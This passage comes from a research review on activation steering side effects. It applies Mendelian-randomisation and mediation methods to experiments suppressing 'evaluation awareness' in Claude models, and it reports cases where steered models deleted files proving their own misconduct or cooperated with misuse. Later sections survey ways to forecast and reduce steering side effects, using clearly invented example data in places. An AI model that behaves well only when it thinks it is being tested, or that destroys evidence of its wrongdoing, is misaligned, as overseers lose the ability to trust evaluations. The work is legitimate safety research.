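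One example is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers at Anthropic have suppressed it by steering and found that some models then misbehave more. If they misbehave more because they no longer recognise the test, the side effect is mediated, and good behaviour on tests is a poor guide to behaviour in real use. If the steering vectors also weaken the model's objections to wrongdoing, part of the effect is direct, and that part is weak evidence about behaviour in real use.

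### From variants to vectors

The instruments are steering vectors that reduce evaluation awareness. The exposure is how strongly the model treats the situation as a test, and the outcome is how often it takes a misaligned action, such as deleting incriminating files. For each vector, we measure the fall in awareness (g) and the rise in misaligned actions (T), then plot T against g.

The following data are invented. Six steering vectors of equal length each have a direct effect d on misbehaviour and lower awareness by g points. Each point of awareness lost adds 0.1 points of misbehaviour, so the total effect is T = d + 0.1g.

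| Vector | Fall in awareness, in points (g) | Direct effect, in points (d) | Rise in misaligned actions, in points (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | 3 | 9 |

A researcher would see only g and T. A line fitted through the origin has a slope of 0.146, which overstates the effect of awareness by almost half. The MR-Egger line has a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of 2. The intercept correctly implies that a vector with no effect on awareness would still raise misaligned actions by 2 points on average.

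Real data would be much noisier. If each rate came from 100 prompts, its standard error would be about 2 points, and so would the intercept's, so six vectors could not distinguish an intercept of 2 from zero. Sixty vectors with the same spread would reduce the intercept's standard error to about 0.7, but only if they were really different, because near-copies of one vector would share the same direct effect and add little information. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* treats whether behaviour determines a unique vector as a question that earlier steering methods left unsolved.

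Every T is a difference from the unsteered run, so an error in that run shifts them all. If the unsteered rate is 2 points too low by chance, every T is 2 points too high, and the intercept rises by 2 points even without any direct effect. Repeating the unsteered run many times is an easy way to avoid this.

Even a precise result would describe only the average direct effect across features. Positive and negative direct effects can cancel out, so an intercept of zero can't show that any particular feature is free of direct side effects.

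### The choice of steering strength

The freedom to choose how strongly to apply each steering vector can ruin the test.

A vector counts as one instrument, however many strengths we test it at. Suppose we use only vector 1, at one, two and three times its original strength. If its effects grow in proportion to strength, awareness falls by 10, 20 and 30 points and misaligned actions rise by 4, 8 and 12. These points lie on a line through the origin, so the intercept is zero, even though three quarters of the vector's effect is direct.

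Using different strengths for different vectors also distorts the result. If we double the strength of vector 1 and leave the other five alone, the MR-Egger slope falls from 0.10 to 0.07 and the intercept rises from 2 to 3.6, although the model hasn't changed. Researchers should fix a common scale before they look at the results. They could give all vectors the same length or, better, adjust their strengths so that they all disturb the model equally on unrelated prompts.

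Giving the vectors a common length also has a drawback, because one that consists mostly of evaluation awareness has less length left for anything else. The strongest instruments may therefore have the smallest direct effects, which would make the slope too low and the intercept too high.

### Which assumptions hold?

Steering satisfies the independence assumption better than genetics does, because the experimenter chooses which vector to add and no outside factor can influence both that choice and the outcome.

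Relevance is easy to check, but researchers must measure the exposure after the steered layer. At the steered layer, adding αv automatically changes any measurement along v, even if this has no effect on the rest of the model. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) scores how strongly a text expresses a concept by comparing the steered activations with the steering direction, so part of the score may reflect the added vector rather than a change in the text.

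If researchers keep only the vectors that reduced awareness most in a pilot run, chance will have exaggerated some of those reductions, a bias geneticists call the *winner's curse*. *Correction for Weak IV Bias and Winner's Curse in Mendelian Randomization* (2025) observes that earlier refinements of MR-Egger don't correct for this bias and measurement error at the same time. Researchers steering a model can avoid the winner's curse by measuring the chosen vectors' effects again on new prompts.

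The exclusion restriction, which requires that a vector affect misbehaviour *only* through awareness, is much less secure. Feldman and colleagues met the same problem when they used SAE features to write texts for experiments on human readers. A researcher might steer a public comment to make it more civil and randomly assign readers to the original or the steered version. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but the texts may still differ in more than civility, because steering is, as Feldman and colleagues put it, "rarely 'surgical'".

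Feldman and colleagues address this by statistically controlling for the text's other properties, using an *embedding*, a vector that summarises the text. A detailed embedding can also be used to tell whether the text was steered, so no steered and unsteered texts are comparable, while a crude one misses side effects. They therefore remove information about the intended concept from the embedding before using it as a control, which greatly improved their estimates in simulations. But if steering for civility always lengthened a comment in exact proportion to its civility, no statistical adjustment could separate the effects of civility and length.

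MR-Egger has the same weakness. It allows direct effects if they are unrelated to the vectors' effects on the exposure (the InSIDE assumption), but steering vectors probably often violate this. Ong and colleagues found that one pattern, roughly how much a model elaborates, accounts for most of the variance in side effects. Awareness vectors might similarly share a component of general suspicion that also affects misbehaviour other than through awareness. If the vectors differ only in how much of this component they contain, their direct effects are proportional to their effects on awareness, so the slope includes the direct effects and the intercept is zero.

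Measuring suspicion as a second exposure could help. *Extending the MR-Egger method for multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2017) combines measured pathways with an intercept for unmeasured ones. But this needs vectors that change suspicion and awareness in different proportions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* about a method for finding concepts in a model's activations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't recover either separately.

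MR-Egger also assumes that misbehaviour changes linearly with awareness, but there may be a threshold. Suppose that the six vectors have no direct effects, and that misbehaviour begins only once awareness has fallen by more than 40 points. If the fifth and sixth vectors then raise misbehaviour by 2 and 4 points and the others have no effect, the intercept is −1.6. This looks like direct pleiotropy, but it comes entirely from the threshold. Similarly, if a model never misbehaves without steering, protective effects can't be detected because its misbehaviour rate can't fall below zero.

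Scoring exposure and outcome from the same text is risky as well. An answer that happens to mention a test may also happen to be a refusal, so chance errors in the two scores will be correlated. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness on half the prompts and misbehaviour on the other half. If the judge is more lenient whenever the model mentions a test, splitting the prompts won't correct that, and researchers would have to delete such remarks before scoring misbehaviour.

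Researchers can also read a model's awareness of being tested from its activations instead of its text. A method published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research, trains two models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. In Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning it.

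### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

The closest thing to real data for this test comes from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025). Anthropic suppressed 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were each the difference between two prompts, such as one that called the scenario fictional and one that called it real.

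The main test used 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in over 80% of them and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made it mention tests significantly less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors but was between 0% and 5% with most of the 14. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

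Anthropic plotted misaligned actions against spoken awareness for each vector, which is essentially the plot that MR-Egger needs, but did not fit a line to separate direct from mediated effects. A fit would be hard to interpret because Anthropic scaled the SAE features to a common length but not the prompt-based vectors, and because with 100 scenarios, the difference between 1% and 3% is two answers.

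The effect of awareness also seems to depend on the test and the model. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and suppressing this awareness raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to only a few percent. In tests involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Suppression had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 than on the final one. Anthropic concludes that the final model behaves well partly because of evaluation awareness, but that training also improved its behaviour in other ways.

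A single steering result can have several explanations. In one example, the model had access to files proving its own misconduct and an opportunity to delete them. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. After Anthropic suppressed a vector that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation, the model deleted the files without discussing the ethics. Unspoken awareness of being tested may have restrained it before. But Anthropic also suggests that steering may have put the model into a mode of taking every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning.

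The model's output is therefore an imperfect measure of the exposure. For the blackmail tests in the *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (February 2026), Anthropic used another model to interpret activations from 50 randomly chosen tokens per answer. Suppression nearly eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. A plot based only on the model's output would greatly overstate how much suppression reduced awareness.

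Spoken awareness may not cause the good behaviour. Anthropic noticed a noisy trend in Sonnet 4.5 that settings with less spoken awareness had more concerning behaviour. Saying "this is a test" could itself restrain the model, or an internal representation of being tested could produce both the remark and the restraint. MR-Egger would give a positive slope and an intercept of zero in either case. Researchers could help distinguish the two explanations by deleting the remark from an unsteered answer and letting the model continue.

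Outside Anthropic, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that steering test awareness can change how readily reasoning models comply with harmful requests.

### What random vectors rule out

Anthropic also steered Sonnet 4.5 with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced spoken awareness less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the 8–9% rate didn't come just from disturbing the model.

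In MR-Egger terms, random features are weak instruments, and their effect on misbehaviour is close to a direct measurement of the intercept, but only for random features. A typical random feature has nothing to do with ethics or suspicion, so steering with it can't show whether the chosen vectors contain those concepts. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might combine evaluation awareness with alignment, but considers this less likely because the prompts didn't mention good or bad behaviour and the features' activating examples didn't suggest ethics. Those reasons concern what the vectors were built from and what activates them, which can be a poor guide to their effects.

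Later system cards report repeats of the experiment with different vectors and controls. The table compares the results of automated audits, in which another model leads Claude through a wide range of scenarios.

| Model | Vectors suppressed | Random controls | Effect on misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAE features and prompt differences | SAE features | Several vectors increased it, the strongest by much more than the controls |
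| Claude Opus 4.5 | SAE features and prompt differences | SAE features | Modest increase, with similar but weaker effects from the controls |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four prompt differences | Differences between unrelated prompts | Moderate increase from one vector, much smaller effects from the others and the controls |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Three prompt differences | Differences between unrelated prompts | Moderate increase from all three, smaller effects from the controls |

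Random features also increased misbehaviour in Opus 4.5, so Anthropic attributes part of the effect to steering itself, which pushes the model outside its normal range. In separate tests of deception and sycophancy, random vectors sometimes changed the scores as much as the awareness vectors did, and some awareness vectors improved the model's behaviour. Without the random controls, the vectors that made the scores worse could have looked like evidence that Opus 4.5 behaves well only when it recognises a test.

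The newer controls are better because Anthropic built them the same way as the awareness vectors, for example by contrasting a train that arrived with a train that left. But they still don't match the awareness vectors in meaning. A stricter control would use vectors for related concepts, such as suspicion of fraud or moral disapproval, that leave evaluation awareness unchanged. If these vectors also raised misbehaviour, the direct route would be much more plausible.

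The kinds of misbehaviour that increased also suggest a direct route. In Opus 4.6, cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most. In the *Claude Mythos Preview* system card (April 2026), Anthropic again found the largest increase in cooperation with misuse, and limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering.

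If these models behaved well mainly because they thought someone was watching, suppression should probably have increased deception and power-seeking more. The results seem to fit a general loss of suspicion better. Anthropic similarly suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. In that case, the model might be just as suspicious of a real criminal, and suppressing its suspicion would make it look less safe than it is.

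### Holding the intermediate state fixed

A researcher who steers a model can add the vector while holding the intermediate state at its unsteered value, which geneticists can't do. This is a form of *causal mediation analysis*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains how to treat a transformer as a causal model, in which a researcher sets one part to a chosen value and lets the effects spread through the rest.

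Let Y(v, M(v)) be the rate of misaligned actions when we add vector v and let awareness M change as it normally would. Y(v, M(0)) is the rate when we add v but hold awareness at its unsteered value, and Y(0, M(0)) is the unsteered rate. The total effect is then

T = [Y(v, M(v)) − Y(v, M(0))] + [Y(v, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

where the first bracket is the mediated effect and the second is the direct effect. Suppose that vector 6 in the invented data raises misaligned actions from 0% to 9%, and that the rate is 3% when we hold awareness fixed. The mediated effect is 6 points and the direct effect is 3. This result needs neither InSIDE nor any other vectors.

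An experimenter would record the model's reading of awareness at a later layer without steering, then steer at an earlier layer and reset the later reading to the recorded value. But once the steered model generates a different word, its tokens no longer match those of the unsteered run. The experimenter can avoid this problem by running both versions on the same fixed text and comparing their next-token probabilities, or by holding awareness at its average unsteered value during free generation.

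Che and Li used a test of this kind, which they call *downstream rescue*. They edited the model at an early point, restored a candidate feature later, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. In one experiment, they edited features that a small model uses to match verbs to singular and plural subjects. Restoring 147 features further along reversed 88% of the effect, so most of it evidently passed through those features.

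The result was very different for directions that represent whether a model knows the person or thing in a question. Che and Li measured how often the model declined to answer. Restoring the direction reversed 26% of the effect in a Llama model and only 9% in a Gemma model. If knowledge is spread over many directions, restoring one leaves the others changed, so the remaining 91% in Gemma would include much of the mediated effect as well as any direct effect.

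Choosing a broader mediator leads to the opposite error. In another experiment, Gemma answered questions about an entity more accurately when they used its common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, nearly the full difference of 11.2. Copying only the value of one SAE feature for known entities changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The whole activation contains nearly everything the model computed about the name, so this result doesn't show which concept was responsible. Likewise, resetting the whole activation after steering could make almost any side effect look mediated. The mediator has to include all of evaluation awareness and as little else as possible, but nobody knows exactly what to include.

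The result can also depend on which combination of steering and mediator one tests. Suppose a model misbehaves only if its evaluation awareness and ethical objections are both weak, and a vector weakens both. Holding awareness at its unsteered value prevents all misbehaviour, so awareness appears to mediate the whole effect. But lowering awareness alone in an unsteered model causes no misbehaviour, which suggests that it mediates none of the effect. Both results are correct, because misbehaviour requires both changes.

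Che and Li found a large difference of this kind on ordinary prompts. In the Llama model, copying the direction's value from a prompt about an unknown entity into one about a known entity reproduced 89% of the natural difference in how often the model declined. Copying the value the other way removed only 7% of it. A study that ran only one of these tests could conclude that the direction explains nearly all of the natural difference or almost none of it, depending on the test.

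Compensation may explain part of that gap. *The Hydra Effect* describes how later parts of a model can make up for a part that researchers have removed. If other components restore some of the information about being tested, holding one awareness direction fixed will give a misleading estimate of how much that direction normally contributes. The result also depends on how researchers write a value into the model. Che and Li restored the same 147 features with two methods. The one that matched the requested values more precisely reversed 56% of the effect, while the other reversed 88%. The two methods changed other parts of the activation differently, and later layers use the whole activation.

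We should therefore describe mediation results more narrowly than "the side effect is direct". Joshi and colleagues recommend stating exactly which quantity an experiment estimates and which interventions it covers. For example, if changing an activation causes refusals, that shows what the change does under the tested conditions, but not that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues also consider most claims about what would have happened on the same prompt unverifiable without controlled supervision. Y(v, M(0)) is easier to obtain than most such quantities because we can run the model and measure it. It is harder to verify that the state we held fixed was evaluation awareness.

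Models in which the mediated effect is already known would help to test both methods. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to behave differently when someone is evaluating them. Researchers could train one model to misbehave only when it believes it is not in a test, and another to misbehave equally often either way. A good method should find a large mediated effect of suppressing evaluation awareness in the first model and none in the second, even when the steering vector also contains a concept that directly increases misbehaviour.

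## Can side effects be predicted and reduced?

Before steering a model, researchers can often predict whether a large side effect will be an increase or a decrease. They can also limit the damage to fluency and general ability. Keeping other behaviours unchanged is harder, because most methods protect only what someone thought to measure and some side effects follow from the intended change itself.

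### Forecasts from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers per model to measure side effects directly. Their forecasting method needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, scored by the same judge.

The method has two parts. For each behaviour j, they fitted a *probe*, a vector rⱼ whose dot product with an activation predicts the judge's score for that behaviour. The probes read a layer four or five layers after the steered one. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation at this later layer from the activation at the steered layer. Adding the steering vector vᵢ at the earlier layer should therefore add about Wvᵢ at the later one, so the predicted effect of steering i on behaviour j is proportional to

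(Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

The expression equals vᵢ·(Wᵀrⱼ), so this is the local linear account with Wᵀrⱼ as the estimate of behaviour j's gradient. Because the method uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other, it can predict that steering towards A raises B while steering towards B lowers A, which cosine similarity can't. It can also predict effects on behaviours that have no working steering vector.

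To test the method, Ong and colleagues ranked behaviours by their predicted change and compared that ranking with the measured one. They excluded behaviours that the probes could not reliably detect in unsteered answers, leaving 37 to 46 of the 67. For new steering vectors, the rank correlation was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Two halves of the measured data had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecasts leave most of the predictable pattern unexplained. Comparing written descriptions of the behaviours gave only 0.07 to 0.10, so people who guess at side effects from the names of behaviours will probably do badly too.

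The method is most useful for predicting the direction of side effects. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

The forecast is less useful for predicting how large a side effect will be. A simple average of how much each behaviour moved under *other* steering vectors was better at identifying the largest side effects. Some behaviours evidently move a lot regardless of what is steered. Calculating the average requires data from earlier steering experiments, but anyone with that data could use the average to decide which behaviours to test and the forecast to predict which way they will move.

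Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the probes the actual change in activation instead of Wvᵢ, the correlation for new steering vectors rose only from 0.39 to 0.45 on Gemma-3-12B and fell slightly on the other two models. A probe learns whatever accompanies a behaviour in ordinary answers. If a model usually shows initiative in long answers, the probe for initiative may partly detect length, and the forecast will then wrongly predict that a vector that only lengthens answers also raises initiative. Geneticists make a similar mistake when they attribute a trait to a variant that is merely near the one that causes it.

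### Screening features before steering

Duan tried to predict which SAE features would steer cleanly, using 300 features from each of four combinations of model and dictionary. He added each feature's decoder vector at a strength of 1 to the last token of short Wikipedia passages, including some where the feature was strongly active and others where it was weak or absent.

Duan scored each feature in two ways. Let Δₚ be the change in the logits for passage p, and let Δ̄ be the average change over all passages. Then

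stability = average of |cos(Δₚ, Δ̄)|

collateral = (average number of later SAE features that change by more than 0.05) / (average length of Δₚ)

Stability is 1 if steering always moves the logits along the same line, and close to 0 if the direction varies from passage to passage. Dividing by the length of Δₚ prevents a feature from looking clean just because its effect is small.

Neither score directly measures side effects on behaviour. A feature for copying would have low stability even if copying is the only behaviour it changes, while a feature that always makes the model ruder as well as briefer could be perfectly stable.

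The predictors are properties that Duan could compute without steering. One is *crowding*, the average overlap between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours. Another is the *direct-logit footprint*, the size of the logit change that the decoder vector would cause if it were passed directly to the output matrix. Others describe when the feature is active and which features are active alongside it. Predictions from a regression on these properties, excluding how strongly the feature activates, had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features that changed. This count is not divided by the size of the effect, so the regression may partly predict how strongly a feature steers.

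A more practical test was to use the regression to rank held-out features, then steer on new passages with those it predicted to be cleanest and messiest. Each group had 25 to 32 features.

| Model | Best single predictor | Stability: clean, messy | Collateral: clean, messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Crowding | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Footprint for collateral, crowding for stability | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.68, 0.71 (not significant) |
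| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the encoder vector | 0.174, 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433, 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Footprint for collateral, length of the decoder vector for stability | 0.220, 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209, 0.281 |

The clean group had 26% less collateral than the messy group in Llama, 13% less in GPT-2 and only 4% less in Gemma. Both scores improved only in GPT-2. These comparisons are between the best and worst candidates, so someone who would otherwise pick a feature at random has less to gain. In GPT-2, the clean group's advantage in stability was 0.071 over the messy group but 0.032 over random features.

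The best predictor probably differs between settings because the dictionaries differ. Crowding can distinguish clean features from messy ones only if some features are crowded. The GPT-2 and Pythia dictionaries were the most crowded on average. Gemma's was much less crowded but had many more features active together, and Llama's features varied most in their direct-logit footprints. These differences fit the table fairly well, but the four settings also differ in model, type of SAE and choice of layers, so Duan treats them as context, not as a causal explanation. When he replaced Llama's dictionary with one four times as large, the regression still worked, but the advantage of screening shifted from collateral to stability. Anyone screening features this way should therefore refit the regression for each dictionary.

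*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses geometry to predict how strongly a feature must be steered to have an effect. Depending on the layer, between 2.7% and 46% of features in a 9-billion-parameter model did not respond sufficiently even at the highest strength tested. This is indirectly relevant to side effects, because a feature that needs strong steering is more likely to push the model outside its normal range.

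### When can a vector leave another behaviour alone?

Let g be the gradient of the intended behaviour, and let g₁, g₂, … be the gradients of the behaviours to protect. If steering is weak enough for the linear account to hold, adding a vector v increases the intended behaviour without changing the protected ones exactly when g·v is positive and every gⱼ·v is zero.

Such a vector exists if and only if g lies outside the *span* of the protected gradients, meaning g is not a weighted sum of them. If g were a weighted sum of them, g·v would be the same weighted sum of zeros, which is zero. Otherwise, we can subtract from g its projection onto the span. The remainder is at right angles to every protected gradient but has a positive dot product with g, so steering along it works.

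Protection has a cost in length. Suppose there are two behaviours whose gradients have length one and a cosine of 0.8, for example g = (1, 0) and g₁ = (0.8, 0.6). Adding the vector (1, 0) raises the intended behaviour by 1 and the other by 0.8. Adding (1, −1.33) also raises the intended behaviour by 1, but changes the other by 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. This vector is 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as long. If c is the cosine between the gradients, the factor is

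1/√(1 − c²)

which is 3.2 for a cosine of 0.95 and 7.1 for 0.99. A longer vector takes the model further from its normal range. If the resulting disturbance grows with the square of the length, a vector 1.67 times as long causes 2.8 times as much of it.

If behaviours were unrelated and their gradients random, protecting 66 of them in a stream with 4,096 dimensions would shorten g by less than 1%. But the gradients of real behaviours aren't random. Ong and colleagues found that about five patterns account for most of the variation in their matrix. If this is because many behaviours have similar gradients, protecting a few of them could leave little of g.

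The gradients also differ between prompts. Protecting 66 behaviours exactly on each of 96 prompts would impose 6,336 conditions. If at least 4,096 of these were independent, only the zero vector would satisfy them all. In practice, the aim has to be keeping changes in those behaviours small on average.

#### Mediated side effects

If the second behaviour changes only because the first one does, its gradient is a multiple of the first behaviour's gradient. The cosine between the two gradients is then 1 or −1, and no steering vector can change one behaviour without changing the other. This would happen if brevity alone made answers seem less expert.

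The calculation can be misleading when the connection runs through the text the model generates, because gradients computed on a fixed text don't include it. A vector can therefore satisfy the condition and still change the second behaviour once the model writes its own answers.

Mediation is less of an obstacle if the vector can also change the second behaviour directly. Suppose each unit of brevity lowers apparent expertise by 0.5. A vector that shortens answers by one unit and separately raises apparent expertise by 0.5, perhaps by adding technical terms, would leave apparent expertise unchanged. But the two effects would have to cancel on every kind of prompt, and a small change in either would bring the side effect back.

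#### Behaviours that nobody listed

Protecting one behaviour can harm another. Suppose the two-dimensional example has a third behaviour with gradient (0, 1). The original vector, (1, 0), doesn't affect it. The corrected vector, (1, −1.33), lowers it by 1.33, which is larger than the 0.8 side effect that the correction removed from the second behaviour. Someone who measured only the first two behaviours would find no side effects.

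Methods that protect a chosen behaviour can still be useful. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* searches for a part of the steering vector that weakens a model's safety and can be removed without losing the intended effect or making the model refuse harmless requests. The search finds a single direction, and removing it largely restores safety, even against types of attack that were not included in the search. *OPIUM* instead builds a new vector that keeps the original's effect on later activations, except on prompts where the original causes problems. On those prompts, the new vector imitates a safer model. Both methods require someone to specify in advance what to protect.

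### Why perpendicular steering vectors still interfere

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether making the *steering vectors* for different behaviours perpendicular to one another is enough to prevent side effects. They used the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered two models towards and away from each trait, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. They then repeated the test with exactly perpendicular versions of the five vectors.

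The table averages their results over the five traits. The intended effect is the difference in a trait between steering towards it and steering away from it. The side effect is the largest absolute difference in any other trait.

| Model | Steering vectors | Intended effect | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | Perpendicular | 3.14 | 2.86 |
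| Mistral-8B | Original | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-8B | Perpendicular | 2.34 | 2.24 |

Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effect by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Mistral, leaving it about as large as the intended effect. Fluency also seems to have declined. It fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering towards openness and from 3.8 to 2.8 when steering away from it, although the 5.0 and 3.8 come from an earlier paper by the same group.

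In the linear account, adding v₁ changes the second behaviour by v₁·g₂, where g₂ is that behaviour's gradient. This doesn't depend on v₂, so making the two steering vectors perpendicular doesn't prevent side effects. For example, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if g₂ = (0.8, 0.6), v₁ still changes the second behaviour by 0.8. To protect a trait, the steering vector has to be perpendicular to that trait's gradient.

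It might not be possible to steer some personality traits separately. Bhandari and colleagues found that steering towards openness also raised agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion and lowered neuroticism, which they interpret as movement along a broader social axis. The judge may also rate pleasant answers favourably on every trait. The steering was also very strong, given that scores on this scale can differ by at most 4 points, and weaker steering might have been more specific.

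Perpendicular vectors may be more useful for combining traits. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) make their vectors perpendicular so that a user can set several traits at once. This doesn't require each vector to affect only one trait, because the user can correct the other traits with the other vectors.

### Choosing and building better vectors

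One of the simplest improvements is to discard features that steer badly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish *input features*, which detect something in the text, from *output features*, which affect what the model writes next. They multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the output matrix to find the tokens it should promote. They then amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and gave it a high *output score* if this made those tokens much more likely.

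Few features had both a strong input role and a strong output role. An input feature for the word "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". An output feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Input features were common in the first half of the model's layers and output features in the last third.

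Arad and colleagues report that selecting features makes SAE steering two to three times better on *AxBench* than the scores *AxBench* originally reported for SAEs. Their own scores without selection were already higher than the original ones. Selection raised them from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. The selected features also scored above the published results for difference-of-means vectors (0.322 and 0.158), though the two methods were tested on different sets of concepts.

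Arad and colleagues didn't measure effects on other behaviours. Selecting output features should still prevent one kind of side effect, the damage from turning up an ineffective feature until the output changes. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't the best set to steer with, and suggests adding related features that the same concept has split into.

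Chalnev and colleagues went further in 2024 and built new vectors from measured effects. They steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 different vectors, let it write, and recorded how the average activity of 16,384 SAE features changed in the resulting text. Because they measured the finished text, their data include side effects that arise as the model reads its own output. They then fitted a linear map from a steering vector x to its effects y,

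y = xM + b

To target feature j, they used the vector

s = Mⱼ/|Mⱼ| − Mb/|Mb|

where Mⱼ is the column of M for that feature. The first term is the direction that raises feature j fastest. The constant b is the part of the effect that the map predicts for every vector, such as a rise in certain very common features, and the second term pushes against it.

SAE-targeted steering did best on seven of nine topics. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text fitted the topic and how coherent it was, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. At each method's best strength, SAE-targeted steering averaged 0.37, compared with 0.13 for ordinary SAE features and 0.12 for difference-of-means vectors. On the topic of London, the three methods scored 0.575, 0.007 and 0.009 respectively.

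Coherence was the only check on side effects, and it can miss a lot. For example, at very high strengths, the London vector made the model write almost exclusively about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The formula also doesn't hold any particular feature fixed. It couldn't hold all 16,383 other features fixed, because Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions.

### Changing how and where to steer

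Some methods keep the steering direction but change the way they apply it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for a new activation x that has the same length as the original h and a chosen alignment with the steering direction. Among all activations that meet these requirements, their method, COAST, picks the one that minimises

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

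Here Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. The penalty for movement is therefore high along directions in which ordinary activations are large, and low along directions that the model rarely uses. If the penalty is the same in all directions, the best solution is to rotate h towards the steering direction.

When COAST and plain vector addition were equally successful at producing the intended behaviour, accuracy on six small benchmarks was up to 20% higher with COAST. But simple rotation did almost as well as COAST. Averaged over all steering strengths, the two differed by at most 2.1 percentage points in steering success and about 0.3 points in accuracy on any of the four models, and each was sometimes ahead. Most of the benefit over addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, and little from penalising changes in some directions more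 than others.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that their damage measure correlates strongly with lost accuracy (r below −0.9). Each data point was one method at one strength. Stronger steering increases both damage and lost accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with strength would correlate with accuracy. Comparing different vectors with the same intended effect would be more informative.

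In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue that steering harms reasoning and retrieval mainly by changing how well queries match keys, which draws attention away from important tokens. Their method preserves the model's attention to a small set of these tokens. This could help reduce side effects that arise through attention, even when nobody has listed the behaviours that steering would harm.

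Another option is to steer only the parts of the model that carry the intended behaviour. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) ran a model on a prompt that asked for prose, but replaced one attention head's output with its output on an otherwise identical prompt that asked for verse. They measured how much more likely the verse answer became, ranked the heads by this effect, and steered only the top few.

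They tested this method on verse, refusal and sycophancy in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if it got full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all the strengths and numbers of heads they tried, their method succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 34% for heads chosen with probes and 27% for heads chosen at random. With well-chosen settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of model and task.

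That doesn't establish that steering fewer heads has fewer side effects. Requiring relevant and fluent answers rules out obvious damage, but a model could meet that requirement while becoming more sycophantic or less honest. Steering all the heads sometimes worked equally well, and for sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads in one model could succeed every time. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect careful selection to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once. The vectors also transferred unevenly to new data, with success rates of 10% to 30% for sycophancy and 20% to 80% for verse.

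### Is there a cleaner vector for the same job?

If many different vectors produce the same intended behaviour, some of them may have fewer side effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, in the linear account, behaviour doesn't determine a unique vector. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in activation into a change in logits. If J sends some direction v₀ to zero, then

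J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output.

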